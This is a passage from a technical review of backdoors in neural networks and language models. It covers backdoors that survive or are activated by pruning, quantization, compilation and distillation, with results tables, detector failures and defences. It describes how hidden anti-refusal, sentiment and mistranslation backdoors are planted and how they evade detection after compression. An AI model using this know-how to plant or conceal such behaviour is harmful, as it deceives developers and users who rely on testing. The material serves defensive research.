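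The combined method did much better than pruning alone, but it includes fine-tuning, which isn't a rewrite. These results give little support to a supplier who claims that pruning a network to save memory also removed any backdoors. Liu and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the combined method would remove every backdoor.

### Pruning language models with known backdoors

For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one experiment, they tested whether backdoors occupy a small part of a model while general abilities are spread throughout it. If so, pruning should destroy the backdoor first. They pruned at levels of 0%, 10%, 50% and 90%, deleting attention heads, MLP layers, the smallest weights in the whole model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights.

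The results depended on which behaviour was planted. When the trigger is present, an anti-refusal backdoor makes the model answer harmful requests, and a sentiment backdoor makes its answers extremely negative. The figures below are approximate averages.

| Backdoor | What they deleted | Attack success rate | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-refusal | Nothing | 21% | 58% |
| Anti-refusal | 50% of attention heads | 10% | 43–45% |
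| Anti-refusal | 50% of MLP layers | 7% | 43–45% |
| Anti-refusal | 50% of individual weights | 2% | 30% |
| Sentiment | Nothing | 46% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 50% of attention heads or MLP layers | 26% | 44% |
| Sentiment | 90% | 61–81% | 24% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the anti-refusal backdoor deteriorated faster than general ability, and that the sentiment backdoor did not. The first conclusion is less secure than it looks in the table, because MMLU questions have four possible answers and guessing scores 25%. Measured from that level, the models with half their heads or half their MLP layers deleted kept about 55% to 60% of their ability. The anti-refusal backdoor kept 48% of its success rate when heads were deleted and 33% when MLP layers were deleted. Only the 33% is clearly lower than the ability that remained. Deleting individual weights nearly eliminated the backdoor, but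 left a model not much better than guessing.

The starting rate of 21% is also low. The best anti-refusal backdoors in the collection succeeded on up to 82% of harmful requests, so the average must include many that never worked well. A damaged model may fail to write a usable harmful answer because it can no longer write a good answer to anything.

At 90% pruning, the measured sentiment backdoor grew as the models' accuracy fell to chance, which is a strong warning against using a model's ability as a guide to whether its backdoor survives. The result may partly reflect the scoring, because another language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative and may have classified some incoherent text that way. Testing the same pruned models on prompts without the trigger would show how much of the negativity depended on it.

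Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, also pruned attention heads, but in BERT, an older and much smaller language model. Their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and had a backdoor that changed negative to positive. The trigger was either an unusual sentence structure or a literary style, such as that of the Bible. Both are harder to spot than a strange word. They tried six ways of choosing which heads to delete. One was to choose the heads whose weights had the least influence on the training loss for clean reviews. After pruning, they fine-tuned the model on clean data.

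With the sentence-structure trigger, the best of the six reduced the share of negative reviews that the model labelled positive from 41.7% to 31.7%. With the style trigger, the best reduced it from 35.4% to 28.1%. Clean accuracy stayed around 92%. Rewriting a review can make it harder to classify even without a backdoor, so a clean model might also label some of these negative reviews positive.

Most of these gains were available without pruning. Chapagain and colleagues fine-tuned the unpruned backdoored model, changing its weights in larger steps than usual. This reduced the rates to 33.4% and 28.2%, nearly as low as with the best pruning method in each case. Accuracy was almost the same as with that method for the sentence-structure trigger (91.5% against 91.6%) and 1.5 points lower for the style trigger. Pruning did make the results more consistent between runs.

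### A backdoor that survives quantization

Quantization usually disturbs a network less than heavy pruning does, so it is also a weak defence. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports that an ordinary backdoor in an image classifier kept an attack success rate near 100% at every precision tested.

Pandey and Ye found the same for two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on German traffic signs. They planted a classic backdoor in both, a small white square that makes the network choose one particular class.

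| Network | Measure | 32 bits | 8 bits (INT8) | 4 bits (INT4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Traffic signs | Accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Traffic signs | Attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

At 4 bits, the CIFAR-10 network lost over 40% of its accuracy, but the backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered images. This is probably because training had taught the network to score one class far above the others when the white square was present, so moderate errors rarely changed the answer. The margins are smaller when the network distinguishes a cat from a dog, so the same errors change more of those answers.

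### Detectors that stopped working

Pandey and Ye then ran five published detection methods on each version of both networks:

- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that makes every image belong to that class. An unusually small change suggests a trigger.
- Activation Clustering checks whether the activations for one class fall into two separate groups.
- Spectral Signatures looks for a single direction in which the activations vary unusually strongly.
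- STRIP blends an input with other images and flags it if the network remains unusually certain of its answer.
- A detector based on Fine-Pruning flags a network that has too many idle units.

At full precision, only Neural Cleanse found the backdoors, one in each network, so the overall detection rate was 2 out of 10, or 20%. The rate fell to 0% at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in only the traffic-sign network.

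The raw numbers help explain the failure. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the size of the change needed for the backdoor's target class was 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 for all classes. That gap is about 4.3 times the typical deviation from the median, above the detector's threshold of 2. On the 8-bit version, every class needed a change of the same size, 27.9, so no class stood out.

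Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat regions and jumps that rounding creates in the function the detector searches. If so, coarser rounding should have made the sizes even more uniform, but at 4 bits they still differed from class to class, although the smallest no longer belonged to the target class. The 4-bit networks held rounded weights but calculated in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, while the 8-bit networks used special integer operations. The search may therefore have failed because it couldn't get usable gradients through those operations. In that case, the backdoor was no better hidden than before, and the detector might find it again in a copy that stores the same rounded weights in an ordinary number format.

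The fall from 20% to 0% is two lost detections, both by the same method. The other four methods had already failed at full precision, where Pandey and Ye used the standard settings from the original publications, so their failure at 8 bits is not evidence about the effect of quantization. The study covers only one simple attack and one small architecture, but it does show that a detector can fail on a quantized network whose backdoor works as well as it did before quantization.

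### When compression can count as cleaning

If the trigger is known, a developer can measure whether compression removed the backdoor. The attack success rate should fall to that of a comparable clean model, and the compressed model's accuracy should stay close to the original's. The developer also needs to measure how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger, because a damaged model may misbehave on every prompt.

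Even then, the mechanism may still be in the weights. The backdoor in the pirate-talking models came back when experimenters trained them to speak normally, so the developer should briefly fine-tune a copy of the compressed model on clean data and test the trigger again. If the attack success rate stays low, the developer can reasonably conclude that compression removed that backdoor. The test wouldn't rule out other backdoors, or the same planted behaviour with a different trigger.

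If the trigger is unknown, pruning idle units may lower the risk, but nobody can measure by how much. Pruning may also remove a safeguard, so the developer should repeat refusal tests and other safety checks on the compressed model.

Detectors need to run both before and after compression. Pandey and Ye recommend scanning at full precision first, since most methods were designed for it. But that scan examines weights that will never be deployed, and compression can activate behaviour that was absent from the original, as the next section explains. For the second scan, the developer can make a copy that stores the rounded weights in an ordinary number format, so that gradient-based detectors can use it, and confirm that it gives the same answers as the deployed version. The developer can check that each detector still works by running it on a few networks with known backdoors, compressed with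 the same tool and settings. If a detector misses those backdoors, a clean result for the deployed network is very weak evidence that it has none.

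## Testing for behaviour that appears only after compression or compilation

A network whose dormant behaviour appears only after a rewrite will pass every test before the rewrite, even one that uses the right trigger. If someone approves the original and then prunes, quantizes or compiles it, they deploy a version that has not been tested.

### Why a harmless original can become a harmful network

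Dormant behaviour usually depends on one set of weights that would produce it on its own and a second set that suppresses it. A rewrite that disturbs the second set exposes the behaviour. Attackers can often guess which weights a pruning tool will delete, because the common scoring methods largely agree on which weights matter least.

Quantization gives attackers a similar opportunity because many different networks round to the same one. Suppose a filter computes the score 0.34x − 0.26x, where x measures how dangerous a text is, and blocks the text if the score is positive. The score equals 0.08x, so the filter blocks every dangerous text. Rounding the weights to the nearest tenth changes the score to 0.3x − 0.3x, which is always zero, so the filter blocks nothing. A filter that computes 0.26x − 0.34x blocks nothing even before rounding, and it rounds to the same network. Dardini, Stanzione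 and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, that two networks with the same quantized version can behave differently before quantization. An attacker can therefore release a well-behaved network that rounds to a malicious one.

Compilation alters only rounding errors, but these can change the answer when two outputs are nearly tied. An attacker can also build a network that magnifies the errors.

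Some dormant behaviour appears only when the model has been rewritten and the input contains a trigger. For example, the compressed image classifiers described below misbehave only on pictures that contain a planted mark. Most of the attacks on language models need no trigger. The compressed model misbehaves on ordinary prompts, so even a short test after compression would usually reveal the problem.

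*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* traces attacks activated by compression to 2021 work on image classifiers, by Tian and colleagues for pruning and Hong and colleagues for quantization. The first such attack on language models followed in 2024. It made quantized models insert unwanted content, refuse harmless requests or write vulnerable code, according to *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026). *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) lists later attacks that work with GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF, others that tamper with the quantization tool, and a related attack activated by fine-tuning.

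### Language models that misbehave once pruned

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) altered five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights so that pruning would make them answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or mention McDonald's. An attacker wouldn't know which pruning method a user would choose, so the researchers tested each model with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. The table gives the lowest and highest rates for three of the models across seven combinations of method and pruning level.

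| Behaviour | Altered model, unpruned | Altered model, pruned | Ordinary model, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 2.0–9.3% | 19.3–95.7% | 2.3–29.3% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 0.5–2.1% | 21.4–98.7% | 0.3–8.7% |
| Mentions McDonald's | 0.1–0.9% | 4.7–99.5% | 0–0.1% |

The attack was often very effective, but not always. The lowest rate in every row was for Llama-3.1-8B after SparseGPT had deleted two of every four weights. On harmful requests, its rate was 19.3%, only slightly higher than the 18.7% for an ordinary Llama pruned the same way.

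Even light pruning could trigger the harmful behaviour. After pruning with Wanda removed 20% of the weights, all three altered models answered more than 91% of harmful requests. Tests on the unpruned models gave little warning of this. Their average benchmark scores were within three points of the ordinary models' scores, and the altered Llama looked safer than the ordinary one, answering 2.0% of harmful requests compared with 7.3%. Quantizing a pruned model didn't reliably weaken the attack. In tests on one model, the attack's success rate after quantization was between 85% and 128% of its previous rate.

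### 2:4 sparsity and low-rank compression

In 2:4 sparsity, a pruning tool sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, normally the two smallest. Some Nvidia chips can run the resulting network up to twice as fast. In *Silent Until Sparse*, Guo, Brau and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in ten image classifiers, designed to stay dormant until this pruning. The average attack success rate was about 4% before pruning and 99.9% after, while accuracy rose by almost a percentage point.

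Many tools reorder a layer's inputs before 2:4 pruning so that more of the large weights survive. The reordering is an exact rewrite, but it changes which weights share a group of four, and so which ones the tool deletes. When Guo and colleagues retested the earlier attack by Tian and colleagues, reordering reduced its average success rate from 99.4% to 67.9%. One version of their own attack stayed at 99.9%, and they proved that reordering can't change which weights the tool deletes in that version.

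Low-rank compression keeps only the largest directions of a weight matrix. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* reports that this can also activate a backdoor. In three image classifiers, keeping 8 of the final layer's 10 directions raised the attack success rate from about 10% to between 96% and 98%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. A clean network would also have an attack success rate of about 10%, because about one image in ten belongs to the target class.

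The backdoor was less well hidden in the language model Phi-2, where it worked on 45.5% of triggered questions before low-rank compression and 86% afterwards. A tester who knew the trigger would have noticed it in the uncompressed model.

### Quantization and the choice of format

Seo and colleagues re-ran three published quantization attacks on four language models with roughly 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They averaged each result over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. The table shows the range across the four models.

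| Attack | Inserts "McDonald's" | Refuses harmless requests | Answers harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELQ (2024) | 16–38% | 11–21% | 82–89% |
| Q-Misalign (2025) | 17–34% | 13–18% | 78–85% |
| ACL (2026) | 55–99% | 34–100% | 88–92% |

At full precision, the corresponding rates never exceeded 15% and were mostly below 4%. Seo and colleagues left out one case, in which the model already answered 67% of harmful requests before quantization.

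Dardini and colleagues altered two translation models so that, once quantized, they would confuse friendly and hostile forces when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. Neither model made the planted error at full precision. With 8-bit weights, one model swapped 56% of the relevant terms and the other 83%. With NF4, a 4-bit format, the rates were 82% and 85%. The messages were synthetic and repetitive, which may have made the swap easier to plant than it would be in real communications.

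They then prepared both models for 8-bit quantization and also tested them in other formats. The first model swapped 84% of the terms at 8 bits, 46% in NF4 and 5% in two other 4-bit formats. The second swapped 86% at 8 bits and about 6% in each of the 4-bit formats. A test in one 4-bit format is therefore weak evidence about another. Choosing a format the attacker didn't expect may defeat an attack, but the user can't know whether it has without testing the quantized model.

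### Behaviour that depends on the compiler

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that compilation can activate a backdoor in language models even if the compiler works as intended. They tested four models, each with 1 to 3 billion weights, on four tasks, such as judging whether a medical treatment is safe. With Inductor, a standard compiler for the PyTorch software library, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time on average, and between 70% and 100% in individual tests. Without compilation, the models answered 93% of triggered inputs correctly. Their accuracy on clean inputs was 100% with and without compilation.

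The backdoor depends entirely on rounding differences, so a graph checker wouldn't detect it. Wang and colleagues found that about 70% to 80% of the difference in the final outputs came from the MLP layers.

Results with CUDAGraphs, another way of running PyTorch models faster, were weaker. Wang and colleagues give an average success rate of 74%, but the individual results in their table average 61%. Without compilation, the models in that table still got 42% of triggered inputs wrong, so the backdoor was only partly dormant. When Wang and colleagues used CUDAGraphs to run a Llama model prepared for Inductor, the success rate fell from 99.7% to 34.4%.

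The trigger in these tests is a set of numbers inserted into the model's internal representation of the prompt, so someone who can only type text probably couldn't supply it. A second attack needs no trigger, but it affects only inputs that the attacker chose in advance.

### How large a change must be to alter an answer

Dormant behaviour can appear only if the rewrite changes the weights (or the arithmetic) enough to alter an answer. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* puts a lower limit on the weight change required. Let m again be the margin, the correct answer's lead over the runner-up, on a particular input. A change to the weights can alter the answer on that input only if

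m ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

Δθ is the list of changes to all the weights, and ‖Δθ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. L is an upper bound on how far the outputs can move per unit of change in the weights. The factor √2 covers the case where the correct answer's output falls while another rises. If the right-hand side is smaller than m, the compression can't change the answer on that input.

Suppose the last layer of a filter receives the activations (3, 4) and only this layer's weights change. L is then the Euclidean length of the activation vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5. The weights for "block" are (0.4, 0.2), which give an output of 2, and the weights for "allow" are (0.2, 0.1), which give 1. The margin is 1, so no weight change smaller than 1/(5√2) ≈ 0.141 can alter the answer.

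| Weight that pruning deletes | ‖Δθ‖ | Does the bound rule out a new answer? | Output for "block" | Output for "allow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in "allow" | 0.1 | Yes | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 in "block" | 0.2 | No | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 in "block" | 0.4 | No | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Only the last deletion changes the answer. The bound can't show that the second is harmless, because a different change of the same size would change the answer. For example, lowering the "block" weights by 0.06 and 0.08 and raising the "allow" weights by the same amounts is a change of only 0.141, yet it makes both outputs 1.5.

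The bound becomes much looser in a deep network. For one image and a ResNet-18 with a pruning-activated backdoor, the margin was 2.55. With 10% of the weights deleted, the right-hand side of the bound was 1.61, which is below the margin, so the answer could not change. The answer changed at 17%, when the right-hand side was about 73. Between 10% and 17%, the bound couldn't distinguish safe pruning from unsafe pruning.

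The paper also derives the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output, under certain conditions on the later layers. In a five-layer test network, this minimum was 0.42 for the first layer and about 0.10 for the last two. No attempt to change the answer by training one layer at a time succeeded with a smaller change. A similar but approximate calculation for Phi-2 also found that later layers were more sensitive. It suggested that low-rank compression could keep only about 1,900 of 2,560 directions, or about 2,100 under a more cautious bound, without changing the outputs on the inputs examined.

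An evaluator could use these calculations to check a list of important inputs, such as requests that a model must refuse. Each result covers only one input, so it can't rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger. For the ResNet-18, L was estimated numerically, but a certificate needs a proven upper bound on L, because a compression may wrongly pass the check if L is too low.

### Defences for quantized language models

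Many quantization attacks depend on exactly how the tool rounds each weight. Adding a little random noise before quantization can therefore disrupt them, and more elaborate defences adjust the weights or the rounding deliberately. Seo and colleagues compared several of these with their own method, ReQOR, which needs both the full-precision and the quantized model:

1. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts and records the inputs to each layer.
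2. It gives the same inputs to the full-precision version of that layer and records how the outputs differ.
3. It finds the main directions of these differences and adds a correction that restores the full-precision output along them.

Giving both versions of a layer the same inputs separates that layer's error from errors in earlier layers. The table's second column gives the highest attack success rate across the four models, three attacks and three behaviours, each result averaged over the formats. The last column covers a different attack, which plants a few extreme weights that widen the rounding steps so much that other weights round to zero.

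| Defence | Highest success rate, first three attacks | Change in MMLU score, in points | Average success rate, extreme-weight attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | (baseline) | 68% |
| Random noise of size 0.001 | 11% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 59% |
| QVec | 6% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 66% |
| QuantGuard | 63% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69% |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 12% | +0.5 to +2.3 | 7% |
| ReQOR, all observed directions | 11% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

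QuantGuard's 63% comes from a single case, and it did about as well as ReQOR in most other cases. Noise works only at the right strength, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily find. Noise at a tenth of the strength in the table left attack success rates of up to 48%, and noise at ten times the table's strength ruined the models.

ReQOR with 32 directions increased the models' average size from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Restoring every observed direction increased it to 4.90 GiB, losing much of the saving from quantization. ReQOR also relies on the full-precision model being harmless, because it would restore any fault already present there. Seo and colleagues didn't test it against attackers who know the defence and design the quantization errors to be small on harmless prompts, and the attacks they did test needed no trigger. A mechanism that responds only to a rare trigger might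 cause almost no difference on the 50 prompts and go uncorrected.

### Defences against pruning-activated behaviour

Egashira and colleagues tested whether calibrating pruning tools on harmful requests paired with refusals would protect a model's refusals. At 50% pruning with SparseGPT, this calibration cut the attack's success rates on three altered models from 36–89% to 0.1–3.7%, but also lowered general benchmark scores by 3 to 4 points. With Wanda, the success rates stayed above 86%. The methods may differ because SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights to fit the calibration texts.

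They also tried putting some deleted weights back. Restoring exactly the weights that had suppressed the behaviour reduced success rates to between 0% and 14%. A real user wouldn't know which weights those were, and with the best available guess, success rates were still as high as 75%.

Fine-tuning a pruned model on general instructions didn't stop it from complying with harmful requests. Adding examples of refusals reduced compliance almost to zero within five training steps. This works well when the problem is known, but a user who hasn't noticed it has no reason to add those examples.

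Guo and colleagues ran two standard backdoor detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, on their unpruned image classifiers, and both missed the target class in all nine networks tested. Before pruning, they also tried a method that removes suspicious channels, but once 2:4 pruning had activated the backdoor, it still worked on at least 96.9% of triggered images. Fine-tuning the pruned networks on clean images didn't remove the backdoor either. Guo and colleagues didn't report running the detectors after pruning, when the backdoor would have been active.

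*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues) describes a method that can remove a dormant backdoor from an image classifier before compression. The method first trains a copy of the network to get clean images wrong. A backdoor tends to survive this training, so the class that the copy still tends to predict is probably the attacker's target. The method then retrains the original network until that class scores well below the leading answer on clean images of other classes. Finally, it deletes the channels that this retraining changed most and fine-tunes the network briefly. By the logic of the margin bound, a wider margin should make it harder for compression to change the answer.

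The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The defenders had a clean sample equal to 1% of the test set. They applied each defence to the original network and measured the attack success rate after compression.

| Defence | Quantization-activated backdoor | Pruning-activated backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| EFRAP, designed for quantization | 0.6% | 99.4% |
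| Logit-Margin Repulsion | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Compared with no defence, Logit-Margin Repulsion lowered accuracy by half a point after quantization and raised it by about two points after pruning. It also cut the average success rate of nine ordinary backdoors from 96.8% to 0.5%. But it assumes the attacker wants one particular class, so it has no obvious equivalent for a language model that writes free text.

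For backdoors that compilation activates, Wang and colleagues suggest adding noise to the inputs, changing the batch size or number format, or fine-tuning briefly on clean data. They call fine-tuning effective but give no measurements for any of these four methods.

### How likely this is without an attacker

In the same experiments, pruning raised the rate at which models that nobody had attacked answered harmful requests, in one case from 7.3% to 29.3%, but those models almost never mentioned McDonald's. This fits the idea that accidental damage mostly weakens safeguards, and that a specific new behaviour normally requires someone to put it there.

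Rounding errors in an ordinary network probably have no particular connection to any one behaviour, so they should mostly make its answers generally worse. In three cases that Seo and colleagues examined closely, quantization changed the layer outputs of attacked models more than those of clean models, and the changes were more concentrated in a few directions. Refusals are a likely exception, because a model may learn how to give harmful answers from its original training text and learn to refuse them only later. If the refusals depend on small weights, compression can expose the older behaviour even if nobody has attacked the model.

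Compilation can also have unplanned effects. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) examined 100 popular networks from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without altering them. In 31 of them, a search after compilation found a pattern that could act as a trigger. The patterns were fairly large, so users are unlikely to produce one by accident, but an attacker could search for one without changing the weights.

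None of this evidence measures how often training alone produces a coherent hidden behaviour that a rewrite then activates, though it suggests that this is much rarer than ordinary damage to safeguards. Evaluators have most cause to worry about a planted mechanism when the original model or the rewriting tool comes from a source they have no reason to trust. In every case, it is worth testing whether the rewritten model still refuses the requests that the original refused.

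### Testing the network that will run

The following procedure tests for both problems. It requires access to the original, and the order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones.

1. Finish the rewrite first. Apply all pruning, rounding and compilation, and load any adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, the attacker supplies only an adapter and leaves the trusted model unchanged. Record the exact files, software versions, compiler settings and hardware.
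2. Run the full set of safety and ability tests on that version, using the same backend (the software and hardware that carry out the calculations) and the same range of batch sizes as in real use. A pass in another 4-bit format or with another compiler doesn't count.
3. Give the original and the rewritten network the same inputs and compare their answers one by one, with random sampling turned off. Include harmful requests, harmless requests that sound harmful, and cases from the intended use where a single wrong word would matter. Overall translation quality, for example, could look acceptable while "friendly" and "hostile" are reversed.
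4. Find out how many differences to expect. Rerun the original with other batch sizes, and apply the same rewrite to a similar network from a trusted source. Then read the differences instead of only counting them. Ten answers with the same unrequested brand name are more suspicious than a hundred small changes in wording.
5. Look for behaviour that needs a trigger. Run backdoor detectors on the rewritten network and search for inputs on which it disagrees with the original. For a compiled network, run this search on the compiled version, because an uncompiled copy has different rounding errors.

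The comparison in step 3 doesn't need many prompts to catch an attack without a trigger. In the weakest result from the pruning experiments, a brand name appeared in 4.7% of answers. The chance of missing it in a test of 100 ordinary prompts is 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 0.8%. A random sample of prompts is still likely to miss an attack that depends on a rare trigger.

If the comparison reveals a coherent new behaviour, it is safer for the developer to stop using the original model, examine the rewriting tool, and start again from a source they can check. Switching to another format isn't enough, because someone may have arranged the original's weights to produce that behaviour, and another rewrite could activate it again. If the only change is a loss of refusals, the developer can try a gentler rewrite or further safety training, then repeat the procedure from the first step.

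## Distilling a model into a new network

Distillation can transfer a backdoor, though it seems safer than pruning, quantization or compilation. Those methods start from the original weights, so a mechanism hidden there can survive the rewrite or become active because of it. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's outputs instead of copying its weights. Two units that cancel each other don't affect those outputs, so training doesn't push the student to reproduce them. But a backdoor can slightly shift the teacher's outputs even when the trigger is absent, and some students learn the whole behaviour from those shifts.

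### Training on text and training on probabilities

In the simpler form of distillation, the developer has the teacher answer a list of prompts and trains the student to predict each token of the answers. If c is the text so far, y is the teacher's next token and p is the student's probability, the loss at that position is

text loss = −log p(y | c)

This requires only black-box access to the teacher. A developer who can also obtain the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match all of them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write this loss as

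probability loss = −Σ q(a | c) · log p(a | c) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, and q is the teacher's probability. H(q) measures the teacher's uncertainty, which the student can't change. KL(q ‖ p) is the KL divergence, which is zero only when the teacher's and student's probabilities are identical.

Suppose an ordinary model would begin its answer to a harmless question with "Sorry" 0.1% of the time, and a backdoored teacher would do so 2% of the time. The teacher's written answer will almost certainly begin with another word, so the text won't show the difference. But the probability loss pushes the student towards 2% on every pass, whatever the teacher wrote. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) similarly found that students trained on a teacher's probabilities acquired information about items the teacher had memorized, even though the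 experimenters had left those items out of the students' own training.

### The same backdoor through both channels

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two channels directly. They trained a Gemma model with 4 billion weights and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion to refuse any request that contained a trigger. They then distilled each teacher into clean students of the same size and smaller, using either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number sequences. None of this data demonstrated the backdoor. The table shows how often each model refused triggered requests, for the trigger that transferred best.

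| Student | Before distillation | Text, questions | Probabilities, questions | Text, numbers | Probabilities, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B (teacher: 100%) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B (teacher: 99%) | 0% | 3.0% | 69.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 6.5% |

The Gemma-4B student that refused 85.5% of triggered requests refused only 4% of the same requests without the trigger, so it had inherited the backdoor rather than a general habit of refusing. Students trained on text refused an average of 1.7% of triggered requests across all four triggers, slightly less than before distillation.

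Benchmark knowledge generally passed through both channels. Mansurov and colleagues trained the Gemma-4B teacher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, then distilled it into a student of the same size using the ordinary questions. The student's GPQA score rose from 29.3% to 35.9% with either channel. But this is only 13 more correct answers out of 198, and most of the experiments used a single training run. Training on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences lowered this student's score by half a percentage point.

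The results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, are more convincing. The smallest Qwen student scored 50.0% before training, 56.3% after training on number sequences from a teacher that had been trained on the benchmark, and 47.4% after training on sequences from a teacher that had not. The Gemma students' scores barely changed, perhaps because they were already high.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to how many prompts each property affects. Learning a subject changes the teacher's output probabilities on many prompts, while a backdoor barely changes them unless the trigger is present. If they are right, distillation tends to remove any behaviour that appears on few prompts, including a safeguard that rarely acts.

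The students that inherited the backdoor worded their refusals differently from the planted sentence. Mansurov and colleagues first counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained that exact sentence, and every student scored 0%, including the one that later scored 85.5%. They then used a language model to judge whether each answer was a refusal, and its judgments agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 answers. An evaluator who searched only for the planted sentence would have reported that distillation had removed the backdoor.

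### Backdoors designed to survive

Earlier evidence had suggested that most backdoors do not transfer to the student, even when it trains on the teacher's probabilities. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled six Llama 2 models with previously published backdoors, using the teachers' probabilities on an ordinary set of instructions. When the trigger was present, the teachers answered between 10% and 93% of harmful requests, but every student answered fewer than 6%. The attackers had chosen triggers that almost never occur in normal text, so the students could learn almost nothing about them from the distillation data.

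De Muri and colleagues then showed that an attacker who expects distillation can do much better. In their design, features common in ordinary data each shift the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, but only a rare combination of them triggers the full behaviour. The teacher's written answers look normal, but the student can learn the pattern from the teacher's probabilities. Attack success rates in students reached about 60%. The backdoor often transferred even when the user chose a dataset the attacker had not expected. Mansurov and colleagues' strongest trigger uses the same design.

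Distillation can transfer a backdoor to a student from another developer. One Llama 2 teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French, and a Mistral student distilled from it answered in French on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of others. Some backdoors became much easier to notice in the student. A Qwen student answered 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger but also 45.3% without it, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed a problem.

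A rare trigger doesn't always stop a backdoor from transferring, either. When the trigger was an invented word, the Gemma-4B student that Mansurov and colleagues trained on probabilities refused 41.5% of triggered requests. This may be because chat models refuse readily, whereas the backdoors in De Muri and colleagues' first experiment had to overcome the student's safety training.

### Measuring what the student inherited

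The distillation data described so far contained no examples of the backdoor at work, but an attacker might slip triggered prompts into the data. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied this case with teachers that refuse when a prompt contains a particular meaningless two-letter string. They distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers with 3 to 4 billion weights into students with 0.5 to 1 billion, using 3,000 prompts, of which 150 contained the trigger. The training loss weighted the teacher's text and its probabilities equally.

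An attack success rate can't distinguish a student that responds to the trigger from one that responds to any odd string. Sumit and colleagues therefore also tested six other two-letter strings and defined selectivity as

S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

where A is the refusal rate with the real trigger and C₁ to C₆ are the rates with the control strings. A selectivity of 1 means that the model always refuses on the trigger and never on the controls. Zero means that the trigger has no special effect.

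The Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at random positions refused 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of those with a control string, so S = 0.96 − 0.51 = 0.45. Their students refused 16% and 19%, so S = −0.03. The students refused about as often with the control string as with the trigger, and they refused 12% of prompts with no added string, so their refusals mostly reflect a general tendency to refuse. The attack success rate alone would therefore overstate how much of the backdoor survived, putting it at a sixth.

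Selectivity can fall even when a backdoor survives, so an auditor also needs the separate refusal rates for the trigger and the control strings. In the matching Gemma experiment, refusals on the trigger fell from nearly 100% to 79%, while refusals on control strings rose from 14% to 26%. The students had inherited the backdoor, but it responded to more inputs. Distillation can also make a backdoor more selective. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, Qwen teachers refused after almost any two-letter ending. Their students still refused on 95% of prompts with the trigger, but on only 44% of those with control strings.

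### Students trained without a teacher

A student can learn a backdoor from poisoned data even if its teacher is clean. To separate the effect of the data from that of the teacher, Sumit and colleagues trained more students on the same prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the 2,850 clean prompts and from the planted refusal on the 150 triggered prompts. The table gives the average selectivity of each kind of student.

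| Model and trigger position | Distilled from a backdoored teacher | Trained without a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, random | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, end of prompt | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, random | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 0.805 | 0.771 |

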